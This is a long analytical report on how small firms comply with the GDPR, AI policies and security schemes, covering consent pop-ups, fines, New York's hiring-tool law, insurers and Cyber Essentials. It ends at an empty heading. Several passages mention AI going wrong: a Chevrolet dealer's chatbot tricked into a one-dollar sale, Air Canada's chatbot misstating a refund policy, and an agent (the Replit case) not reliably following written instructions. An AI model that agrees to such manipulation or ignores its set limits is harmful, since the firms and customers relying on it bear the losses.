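Anyone can sell GDPR advice, because the law requires no licence. *SMEs and the GDPR*, a working draft of the STAR II report by Barnard-Wills and colleagues, lists "a high level of scepticism about GDPR experts and consultants" among its main findings. This finding reflects the opinions of small firms and their associations, and nobody seems to have assessed the quality of the consultants' work.

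Spain's legislators thought bad data protection advice was common enough to outlaw some of the ways it was sold. Sellers had been offering data protection services "at zero cost", paid for with public money that firms can claim for staff training. The data protection act of December 2018 lists several sales methods as unfair competition, including posing as the data protection authority, frightening a business with talk of fines, and supplying documents with a training course to create an appearance of compliance when nobody has checked that the firm complies.

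Even honest advice goes out of date. A consultant who listed a shop's ten uses of personal data in 2018 would not know that the owner switched on a help-desk agent this year. The owner would have to recognize that the change mattered, which takes expertise, and then pay for another visit.

A trade association can answer a question once for hundreds of similar businesses. Camping shops all take deliveries, run newsletters and keep warranty records, so one template record would fit most of them with small changes. Cochrane and colleagues report that the Slovenian and Luxembourg authorities praised associations. Small firms seem more willing to approach an association than a regulator, and some authorities had asked associations to help write their guidance.

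Associations mostly help only their members. Cochrane and colleagues think television and radio might suit firms outside any association, but a radio advert can only make an owner aware of a rule. Many associations also have a conflict of interest because they campaign for lighter rules. That doesn't necessarily make their templates worse, and owners are probably more likely to use a practical form from an organisation they trust than a perfect one from the regulator.

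### Software that promises compliance

For *A Review of existing GDPR Solutions for Citizens and SMEs*, Klinger, Wiesmaier and Heinemann (2023) searched Google as an employee of a small firm might and found about 130 products, most of them through a single review site. Some handle only a website's cookies and privacy notice. Others do one job, such as managing customers' requests for their data, and the largest offer tools for every part of the law.

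Klinger and colleagues compared five products in detail. All five connect to a firm's other systems, search them for personal data and sort what they find by person. When a customer asks for a copy of her data, the software can collect much of it, which no template does. But the firm still has to connect its systems, set up the steps for handling a request and assign employees to whatever the software can't do alone. Klinger and colleagues therefore warn that buying one doesn't make a firm compliant. If a product can't connect to the camping shop's help desk, somebody has to add the help desk's data by hand or leave it out.

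Klinger and colleagues based their review on what the sellers publish and did not try the products. An earlier study by Ryan, Crane and Brennan, which *GDPRValidator* cites, found that such tools came with too little evidence that they worked. With a full suite, the owner also has to trust one more company with the customers' data.

A twelve-person shop is more likely to use a notice generator. Klinger and colleagues list 44 products that help with privacy notices, 18 of them with a free version. The owner answers questions about what data the shop collects and why, and the generator turns the answers into legal wording. One company claims its notices update automatically when the law changes. That would keep the wording current, but the shop could publish a promise that nobody there has read.

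### The contract nobody negotiates

Article 28 of the GDPR sets out what a firm's contract must include when a supplier processes personal data for it. The supplier must act only on the firm's instructions, keep the data secure, help with customers' requests, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It also needs the firm's permission to pass the data to other companies, known as sub-processors.

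A large software company writes one contract for all its customers, and the owner of a small firm accepts it by ticking a box when signing up, even though in principle the customer is in charge and the supplier follows orders. Without paying a lawyer, the firm gets a contract that is probably better than one the owner could have drafted, but it can't change any of the terms. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, this imbalance is no excuse, so a small firm that signs an unlawful contract remains responsible.

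Even a very large customer can sign an inadequate contract with a software supplier. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission's contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft collected and for what purposes. The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after changes to the contract and to how the Commission used the software. A shop paying for twelve accounts lacks the Commission's bargaining power, and its only real alternative is another supplier with a similar contract.

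Few people seem to read these terms. Utz, Holz and colleagues (*Privacy Rarely Considered*, 2022) surveyed 395 people who build or run websites about the outside services they had added. Even for payment services, only about one in six had consulted the terms of service or privacy policy when choosing a provider.

The contract covers what the supplier does with customers' data, but leaves out most of what matters to a firm with an agent, such as how much money the agent may refund. It does apply when the supplier adds a new sub-processor, such as the developer whose model runs the agent. The firm then typically gets an email and a few weeks to object, and may find that its only remedy is to cancel. Consumer chatbot accounts usually come with no such contract. If the marketing employee's private agent reads customers' emails through one of these accounts, the shop is probably missing a contract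 that the law requires.

### Consent pop-ups

Consent pop-ups are the best-studied case of small print that firms buy ready-made, because anyone can visit a website and see what the supplier's product does. EU law requires websites to get consent before using cookies they don't strictly need, such as those that track visitors for advertising. Many sites rent the pop-up from a specialist supplier, called a consent management platform (CMP).

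For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues wrote a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom in September 2019. It recorded the consent pop-ups of the five most common suppliers, which it could read on 680 sites. The researchers then checked these pop-ups against three minimum conditions drawn from EU law. Visitors had to consent by a clear act, such as clicking a button, rather than by scrolling. Rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything. No optional box could start ticked.

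Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 12.6% had one that was as easy to reach as "accept all". The program couldn't check whether the explanations were adequate, so at most 11.8% of the sites could have been lawful.

| Supplier | Sites | Treated scrolling, visiting or similar as consent | Ticked optional boxes in advance | Met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
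| Quantcast | 279 | 0 | 90 | 73 |
| OneTrust | 165 | 118 | 108 | 3 |
| Cookiebot | 85 | 40 | 64 | 2 |
| Crownpeak | 83 | 37 | 67 | 0 |
| TrustArc | 68 | 26 | 53 | 2 |
| All | 680 | 221 | 382 | 80 |

Quantcast supplied 73 of the 80 sites that passed. Of the 401 sites that used other suppliers, fewer than 2% passed. None of Quantcast's customers treated scrolling as consent, whereas 118 of OneTrust's 165 did. Careful site owners are unlikely to have all chosen the same supplier by chance, so the product must explain much of the difference.

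The design also affected whether visitors consented. Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. Most participants were students, so the exact figure may not apply to the shop's customers, but an increase is plausible. This effect gives suppliers a motive to leave the button out, because websites that earn money from advertising want more consent.

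Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022), in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, installed ten consent pop-up services from five suppliers on empty websites and left every setting unchanged, as a busy owner would. Six of the ten made "Accept" stand out more than "Reject", and another had no "Reject" button on its first page. Quantcast's default list named 751 companies that could receive visitors' data, and the owner would have had to remove them by hand.

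The six included all three versions of Cookie Script, which a data protection officer had told the researchers was particularly popular with small firms. It cost at most €9 a month, so price wasn't what kept small firms from having a fair pop-up. Another supplier's free version gave both buttons equal weight. Some suppliers had other priorities. Crownpeak, for example, advertised its product as "Made for Marketers", in contrast to rivals made for compliance. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, cites a finding that 38% of suppliers offered only designs with such nudges.

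Owners could often have changed the defaults, but people seldom do. Utz and colleagues found that few of their respondents reported changing a service's settings, and those who did were often reacting to a court ruling or an authority's guidance. Privacy guidance had called for shortening visitors' IP addresses, but only 24 of the 158 websites in their sample that used Google Analytics used the setting that does this, though not all of those sites were subject to European law. Most respondents were developers, however, and the owner of a tent shop is less likely to open a settings menu.

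The largest study places more emphasis on the role of site owners. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to reconstruct the cookie pop-ups of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries between 2018 and 2024. Among the sites that had a pop-up throughout, the share offering a way to reject cookies rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. In 2024 the share was 55% for Cookiebot's customers, 27% for sites that had built their own pop-up, and 13% for users of a free product called Cookies Consent.

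Dimova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that suppliers contributed little to the improvement. Sites with home-made pop-ups improved at about the same times as the suppliers' customers, and no large supplier ever moved all its customers to a lawful design. This is good evidence that suppliers didn't lead the change, but their defaults could still matter. If suppliers left weak defaults in place, sites improved only when their owners acted, and after six years about 70% of these sites still had no reject option. The archive method missed roughly half of all pop-ups, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute figures.

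In the same data, reject buttons were more common in countries whose authority had published guidance on cookies (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). But authorities that publish guidance may also be stricter, or work in countries where people care more about privacy, which could explain the difference. In France, Dimova and colleagues saw a jump in 2022, after the authority had penalised Google and Meta, but no similar jump after it issued its recommendation.

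### Copying words and copying behaviour

A firm can copy a privacy notice without adopting the practices it describes, as the camping shop did with its two-year limit. But when the shop installs a consent pop-up, visitors see the same buttons whether or not the owner has heard of consent, so one supplier's decision, good or bad, takes effect on thousands of sites.

Compliance software can also offer users a choice without carrying it out. Some browsers can automatically signal to websites that the user doesn't want personal data sold or shared, and sites covered by certain American state laws have to respect that signal. According to the studies reviewed in *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), about half of the publishers that used the advertising industry's standard for recording such choices failed to record the opt-out correctly. In one study, 17% recorded it incorrectly even when the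 visitor had opted out by hand in the site's banner.

Written templates sometimes change practice. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb sent about 500 websites that used OneTrust's pop-up a draft complaint and a step-by-step guide to the settings they needed to change. By August, Dimova and colleagues report, 42% had fixed problems, although noyb still filed 422 formal complaints. The threat and the exact instructions arrived together, so it is impossible to tell how much the instructions did alone. Still, a letter telling the owners to respect their visitors' freedom of choice seems unlikely to have worked as fast.

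Researchers have tested checklists more thoroughly in medicine. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's safety checklist. Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist, and nearly all reported using it in almost every operation. When Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 of these hospitals in 2014, they found no significant fall in deaths. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. But its hospitals had also trained teams to stop and go through the items aloud, while Ontario's figures could count any operation where somebody had filled in the form.

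The templates that worked named a specific action and reached someone who could do it at the right moment. A general privacy notice does neither. A lawyer would prefer "we keep data no longer than necessary", but "open the help desk's settings and set automatic deletion to 24 months" is a much better template for a shop.

### AI policies and agent checklists

Most AI templates now offered to small firms are of the weaker type. Australia's National AI Centre publishes one of the many AI policy templates that a firm can download and adapt. Such policies commonly list the tools staff may use, forbid pasting customers' details into public chatbots, and require a person to check the output. A policy like this is useful, and might stop the marketing employee from connecting a private assistant to the stock database. But its rules are for staff, and they don't change the permissions that let the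 help-desk agent issue refunds.

Checklists for agents address the problem more directly. In December 2025 the security group OWASP published a list of the ten main risks in agent applications, mainly for developers. Like Singapore's framework, though, such a list leaves the owner to find the right settings. The supplier could name them, since it knows the product's settings menu and all its customers have the same one.

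Because agents process text, the owner can now paste the refund policy into the agent's instructions, and the agent will usually follow it. The policy then has more effect than a filed document but, as the Replit case showed, is less dependable than a cap in the payment system.

AI tools have also made these documents very cheap to produce. A chatbot can write an AI policy, a risk assessment and an agent register for a camping shop in a minute or two. Unless the owner finds out whether the agent can overwrite stock records and includes that in the prompt, the chatbot may fill the gap with something plausible. A customer or insurer who reads the shop's AI policy therefore learns even less than before about how the shop runs its agent.

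*GDPRShield* (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025) proposes a more careful design for software developers in small firms. The developer describes a planned feature in a sentence, and the system flags vague terms and asks the developer to clarify them. "User locations", for instance, could mean a city or a live GPS position, and the legal duties differ. The system then explains which parts of the GDPR apply and gives real cases of firms that broke them. Asking is the right idea, because the missing facts usually have to come from the firm. But the paper reports no trial of whether developers would change what they build.

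There is little evidence on whether firms follow their AI policies, and most of it comes from employee surveys. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Two in five employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Nearly half of those who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's rules with it, for example by uploading company information to public tools. People tend to understate their own rule-breaking, so the true share could be higher. The survey covered employers of every size and mostly predates the use of agents at work. No published study appears to have compared small firms' AI policies with the permissions their agents actually have.

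## Fines, customers, insurers and courts as reasons to comply

A template or an adviser makes compliance cheaper, but the owner of a small firm still needs a reason to start. A large company has a compliance department to provide one. Nobody at the camping shop has that job, so the reason has to come from an authority that can fine the shop, or from a customer, an insurer or a court.

### How often a firm is fined

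Between 2018 and 2023, an average of 1.3% of cases before Europe's data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*, noyb's analysis of official statistics. The share was higher in some countries, including Slovakia (6.84%) and Bulgaria (4.19%), according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*.

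The country figures that the EDPB (2026) published for 2025 add up to 2,161 fines, or about one for every 12,000 of the EU's around 26 million enterprises. The fines came to €1.16 billion, but nearly half of that was a single €530 million fine on TikTok. The EDPB doesn't break the figures down by firm size, though the average fine in each country gives a rough indication of the size of the firms fined.

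| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €469,000 | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €139,500 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,300 |
| Slovenia | 80 | €170,000 | €2,100 |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Denmark | 2 | €13,300 | €6,650 |

Slovakia's average fine of €865 suggests that it mostly fines small organisations or private individuals. Germany probably does too, since two fines on one telecoms company account for €45 million of the country's total and the other 497 fines average about €6,300. Ireland fines a few very large companies, and Denmark hardly fines anyone.

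Spain has a reputation as the strictest country on GDPR. ISMS Forum's *Informe de sanciones* ranks it first by number of published sanctions, with nearly three times as many as Italy, but also notes that Spain is more open about them. Slovakia and Germany each issued more fines than Spain in 2025, according to the EDPB. Spanish shop owners may simply read about fines more often than German shop owners do.

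Spain publishes enough data to show what happens to a complaint. The *Memoria Anual 2025*, the annual report of Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), records 30,931 complaints, 64% more than the year before. The authority closed 22,169 cases during the year. It rejected 65% of them on first reading, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It closed another 31% at the next stage, where it normally sends the complaint to the organisation and asks for an explanation. Only 326 cases, or 1.5%, ended in a fine (other official tables give 325 or 324). These cases took an average of 551 days after the authority accepted the complaint.

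The authority opened only 14 cases on its own initiative, down from 42 the year before, so nearly every fine starts with a complaint. Nobody is likely to complain about the camping shop's undeleted messages, because customers cannot see that the shop still has them. Authorities occasionally check without a complaint. In 2025, 32 of them jointly examined how organisations handle deletion requests, but only 764 organisations across Europe responded.

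### The expected cost of a fine

Suppose the camping shop is in Spain. The expected cost of a fine is

expected cost per year = chance of a fine in a year × size of the fine

Spain has roughly 1.3 million firms with employees. If all 326 fines had gone to those firms, a firm's average chance of being fined would be about 1 in 4,000 a year. That overstates the risk for a shop, because some fines go to individuals and many go to banks, energy suppliers and telecoms companies.

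The AEPD's average fine of €148,000 doesn't show what a shop would pay, because eleven fines of more than €1 million make up 60% of the total. The other fines average about €61,000, but many of those were also against large companies. Spanish fines on bars and shops, often for a badly aimed security camera, commonly run from a few hundred to a few thousand euros. At a 1-in-4,000 chance of being fined each year, the expected cost is €1.25 a year for a €5,000 fine and about €15 for a €61,000 fine.

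Compliance costs a shop far more than the fines it can expect. If it costs €1,000 a year, which is the low end of what firms told GDPR.eu they had spent in total, avoiding a €5,000 fine would justify the expense only if the shop had at least a 20% chance of being fined each year. Even after a customer has complained, the expected fine is about €75.

The shop's expected cost from complaint letters may be higher than from fines. In 2025 the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, finished handling 7,841 complaints it had forwarded to organisations, or 24 for every fine. If all of them had gone to firms with employees, such a firm's yearly chance of getting one would be 0.6%. If answering took ten hours at €35 an hour, the expected cost would be about €2 a year. That is still tiny, but to answer the letter, somebody at the shop has to find out what the help desk does with old messages. The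 AEPD closed 2,764 cases because the organisation's response was satisfactory.

### Why fear moves firms anyway

An owner who worked all this out would probably ignore the GDPR, but few do the sums. Owners have heard of fines of up to €20 million and don't know how rare fines are. A small firm also can't spread the cost of a fine across many shops, as a chain with 500 can. A €50,000 fine would be a serious blow to the camping shop, so it makes sense for the owner to pay something to avoid even a small risk of one.

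The best evidence that fear of enforcement can work even when the chance of being caught is low comes from tax. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to about 20,000 small and medium-sized firms. Firms paid more tax when the letter mentioned audits, but those told of a higher chance of an audit did not pay noticeably more than those told of a lower one. The owners seem to have reacted to the thought of an audit and largely ignored its probability.

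Fines on other companies can also prompt small firms to comply, as the penalties on Google and Meta seem to have done with French cookie pop-ups. No small site could expect a fine of that size, but its owner could see what the authority objected to and fix the same problem in an afternoon.

Tax is a favourable case for deterrence, however, because every firm hears from the tax authority regularly. The camping shop may never have had a letter from its data protection authority. Fear fades when nothing happens, which would explain why popular websites' cuts in their use of outside technology companies mostly lasted only months. Fear also leads firms to work on whatever an inspector or a complainant would see first, which for a shop is the privacy notice.

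### New York's law on hiring software

Voluntary AI frameworks carry no fines, so some people would prefer binding rules. New York City has enforced one, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether the tool favours one sex or ethnic group. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law has no exemption for small employers.

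Several months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study could not establish that any employer had broken the law, though the missing audits look like mass disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might give the score less weight than other criteria, which puts the tool outside the law. It might also have sent the notice by email, never have heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a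 breach. When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results. American regulators' rule of thumb is to look more closely at a tool if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 80%, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A bad result can be used in a discrimination lawsuit, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the city's penalty rather than publish. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or small shops.

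In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department received only two complaints in two years, according to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and the department had trouble identifying employers that didn't disclose using it, according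 to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

A twelve-person firm in New York City that uses a hiring tool has the same duties as a bank that uses one, but it can't do much of the compliance work itself. Most employers lease the software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model or its training data. The city regulates the employers because it has no power over software companies based elsewhere. A small employer's realistic option is to ask the supplier for an audit that pools data from several customers, which the rules allow if the employer contributes its own data.

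Anyone checking whether a small firm follows a framework for AI agents would face the same difficulty. An outsider can't tell whether the camping shop's emails come from an agent, let alone whether that agent has a refund cap.

### Questionnaires from large customers

A software company with twelve staff that wants to sell to a bank will usually have to fill in a security questionnaire first. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a widely used one with 261 questions, such as whether the supplier encrypts stored data and reviews who has access to it. The group has since published a version for AI. The bank is often passing on its own legal duties. The GDPR lets a company use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and EU law on financial firms' digital resilience has required banks since January 2025 to manage the risks from their technology suppliers.

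A customer's security questionnaire gives a small firm a much stronger incentive than a fine does. A €50,000 contract that depends on the answers gives the owner a reason to spend a week on security, and a deadline for doing it, whereas the expected fine is a few euros. But most questionnaires rely on the supplier's own answers, and a firm that badly wants the contract has a reason to tick "yes" even when that is untrue. Customers learn more if they ask for evidence, such as a screenshot of the settings or an outside test, though few have time to do this for every supplier.

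This pressure hardly reaches the camping shop, because people buying tents are unlikely to ask how the help desk limits its agent. Few business customers check their suppliers either. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 14% of businesses said they review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

The shop probably gets only one questionnaire, from its card processor. Merchants' contracts require them to meet the card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, and small merchants normally confirm each year that they do. A shop whose processor hosts the payment page has relatively few questions to answer because the processor handles most of the card security. The questionnaire covers the protection of card numbers, so a shop could complete it truthfully even if its agent refunded the same tent twice.

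### Insurers' conditions and AI exclusions

Insurers can ask for specific practices before they sell a policy, and they have a financial reason to care whether the answers are true. Many cyber insurers now expect multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers said the company used it only to protect the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so the company lost its cover after the attack.

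Some insurers have started by limiting their cover for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

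For the camping shop, the exclusion would matter in an unlikely but serious case. Suppose a customer asks whether a gas stove is safe to use inside a closed tent, the agent says yes, and the customer is poisoned by carbon monoxide. An ordinary liability policy might cover the claim, but one with the broad exclusion probably would not. The owner might find out only after the accident, since small firms tend to renew their insurance through a broker without reading the new clauses. The exclusion makes no difference to a mistaken refund, because liability insurance doesn't cover the shop's own losses.

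An exclusion is also a poor incentive, because the insurer refuses to pay whether or not the agent has sensible limits. A discount for firms that cap refunds and stop the agent from giving safety advice would give owners a reason to set those limits. Some insurers are moving in this direction. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and tests agents against it. Its likely customers are companies that sell agents to businesses, so a shop would benefit mainly if the maker of its help-desk software got certified.

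### When a chatbot's promise binds the firm

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal found that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

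The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it applied the ordinary legal rule that a business is responsible for what it tells customers. The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result the same month. It held a business information service responsible for a false notice about a company's finances that the service's software had published without human review.

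Customers can't hold a firm to everything its chatbot says. In December 2023 someone got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell a large SUV for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the offer, and a court probably wouldn't enforce a price that the buyer knew was absurd. A customer who tricked the camping shop's agent into promising a refund would have a weaker case than Moffatt, who asked an honest question and relied on the answer.

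This liability applies to a firm of twelve as much as to an airline. Few people will go to court over an €80 tent, and the owner would usually give in first. The main effect is that the shop can't blame the software. It may not be able to recover the money from the supplier either, since standard contracts often limit what a supplier owes for wrong output. An owner who knows this has a good reason to let the agent quote only approved text on returns and warranties. But small claims seldom make the news, and most owners will not have heard of Moffatt.

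### Legal protection for following a framework

Some American states limit the legal liability of firms that follow a recognised framework. Most of these laws concern data breaches or privacy, and only a few concern AI.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a firm gains | A firm of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act | In force since November 2018 | A defence against certain claims after a data breach | Covered; the programme may suit the firm's size |
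| Tennessee Information Protection Act | In force since July 2025 | A defence in privacy cases, for programmes based on NIST's privacy framework | Normally outside the law, which starts at $25 million in revenue |
| Texas Senate Bill 2610 | In force since September 2025 | No punitive damages after a data breach | Covered, with simpler requirements |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | A defence against the state attorney general | Covered, but rarely at risk |
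| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Replaced before it took effect | A defence for firms following NIST or ISO | None |

The Texas AI law comes closest to rewarding firms for following an AI risk framework. A firm can defend itself if it follows NIST's generative AI profile, or a similar recognised framework, and finds the violation through its own review. But the law mainly bans using AI with intent to cause harm, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging suicide. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem. A shop whose agent makes bad refunds isn't breaking this law, so the defence gives the owner no reason to read the profile's 200 suggested actions.

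Colorado's original AI law would have given firms a stronger reason to comply, because it imposed a duty of care on those using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that applies from January 2027 and drops the requirement to run a risk-management programme. Firms that had started on the NIST framework to qualify for the original law's legal defence lost that reason to continue.

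Legal protection gives a firm little reason to comply when a lawsuit is unlikely, just as a fine does when enforcement is unlikely. If a shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of facing a €20,000 claim, a perfect defence is worth €20 a year to it. The protection is worth more to companies that hold millions of customer records, and those companies usually have lawyers who know about it.

Senate Bill 2610, which covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees, addresses at least part of this problem by requiring less of smaller firms. Those with 100 or more employees have to follow a full security framework, while those with fewer than 20 need only basic measures such as password rules and suitable staff training. The owner of a twelve-person shop could put these in place in a day. No state appears to have written an equally short list of measures for small firms that use AI agents.

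## What voluntary schemes have achieved among small firms

Cyber Essentials, a short list of security measures for firms of any size, has run in Britain since June 2014. It belongs to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises British organisations on cyber attacks, and is usually voluntary for firms that don't sell to the government. Because it has run for twelve years and there are good records of who took part, it is the best available test of what a voluntary scheme achieves among small firms.

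### Five controls and a certificate

According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, the list goes back to investigations of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but their methods were ordinary, and one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

- Firewalls, so that outsiders can reach only the services that have to be on the internet.
- Secure configuration, which includes removing software and accounts nobody needs.
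- Security updates, installed promptly.
- User access control, so that each person can open only what the job requires.
- Malware protection.

Industry experts suggested many more controls for Cyber Essentials, but the NCSC's staff kept the existing five. They considered whether each suggestion would make a tangible difference against attackers using publicly known tools, and they recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive.

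To get the basic certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. The certificate lasts a year. A second level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test of the firm's systems. Assured Cyber Protection, a company that sells certification, quotes £330 plus VAT for the basic assessment of a micro-firm, and larger firms pay more. Only 1.1% of applicants fail, probably because those who fall short can fix the problem and resubmit.

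### Certificates and awareness by firm size

The UK issued 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses official records. CyberSmart, which sells cyber security services, calculated the number of certificates per business with employees. The awareness data come from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which it sponsored with the Home Office. Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses for it between August and December 2025.

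| Staff | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of firms with employees | Firms that had heard of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 10–49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 25% |
| 50–249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 56% |
| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 64% |

The shares in the third column are somewhat too high because charities and public bodies also hold certificates and one organisation can hold several. They would be far lower if the count of firms included the roughly four million British businesses with no employees.

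Lack of awareness is one obstacle. Eleven years after Cyber Essentials began, only one micro-firm in seven had heard of it, even when interviewers named the scheme. Among firms that had heard of it, about 10% of micro-firms appear to hold a certificate, compared with about 80% of large firms (the third column divided by the fourth).

Part of the reason may be that a certificate, at £330, costs more than most attacks seem to. Among businesses that had noticed a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and three quarters put it at £200 or less. One in twenty put it at £4,000 or more, so a careful owner might still buy a certificate to avoid such a loss, though it isn't clearly worth the price.

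Uptake is growing from this low base. The rate among micro-firms rose from 0.99% to 1.44% in two years. It would reach 10% in about ten years if it kept growing by about a fifth each year, but would take nearly forty if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points.

Uptake looks higher in surveys, which rely on what firms say they hold. In DSIT's survey, 12% of businesses with 10 to 49 staff said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, when certificates covered about 7% of them. Across businesses of all sizes, 18% did not know whether they held this or a similar accreditation, although Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security.

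### Whether certification changed anything

A certificate is evidence of a scheme's reach only if the firm would otherwise have lacked the controls. DSIT found that 24% of businesses had technical controls in all five areas, more than had heard of the scheme and about five times as many as said they had a certificate. Most of these firms evidently got their controls some other way, perhaps from an IT contractor or Windows default settings.

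The share has fallen from 29% in 2020/2021, even though the number of certificates issued each year has roughly tripled since 2019. The scheme therefore hasn't made the five controls normal practice, though this doesn't prove the certificates were useless, because 3% of firms are too few to shift a national average.

In late 2023, the research company Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate, and 516 that never had, for the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders. Holders rated, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme. The averages ran from 8.4 for updates, configuration and access control to 9.2 for firewalls, which, taken literally, means certification added little.

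The evaluators suspected that people flatter themselves when they answer such a question, and the interviews support that suspicion. One large company found through Cyber Essentials that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their life and that nobody had been monitoring them. A law firm with 10 to 49 staff tightened its administrator rights, strengthened its passwords and disabled the ports on its desktop computers while working towards its certificate. Such changes in practice were hard to find among small firms preparing for the GDPR.

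Certification companies sent the questionnaire to their customers, so the certified organisations that answered were not a random sample. Pye Tait telephoned uncertified organisations chosen at random within each size band and nation, but only 6% took part. Nearly all of both groups agreed that they took cyber security seriously (96% of certified organisations and 94% of uncertified ones), so answers like these can't show what effect certification had.

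There is better evidence that the controls themselves work. The evaluation cites a 2019 study by Such and colleagues, who identified 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The five controls would have dealt fully with 69% of them and partly with another 29%. The study assumes firms apply the controls properly, which a questionnaire can't guarantee.

Certified firms also seem to stay certified. CyberSmart estimates that 85% to 90% of certificates are renewed each year. Among small firms in general, by contrast, DSIT's latest survey found that the share with a formal cyber security policy fell from 59% to 52% in a year, and the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%. Firms that certify were probably already more committed to security, but an annual renewal deadline must help.

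### The insurance figure

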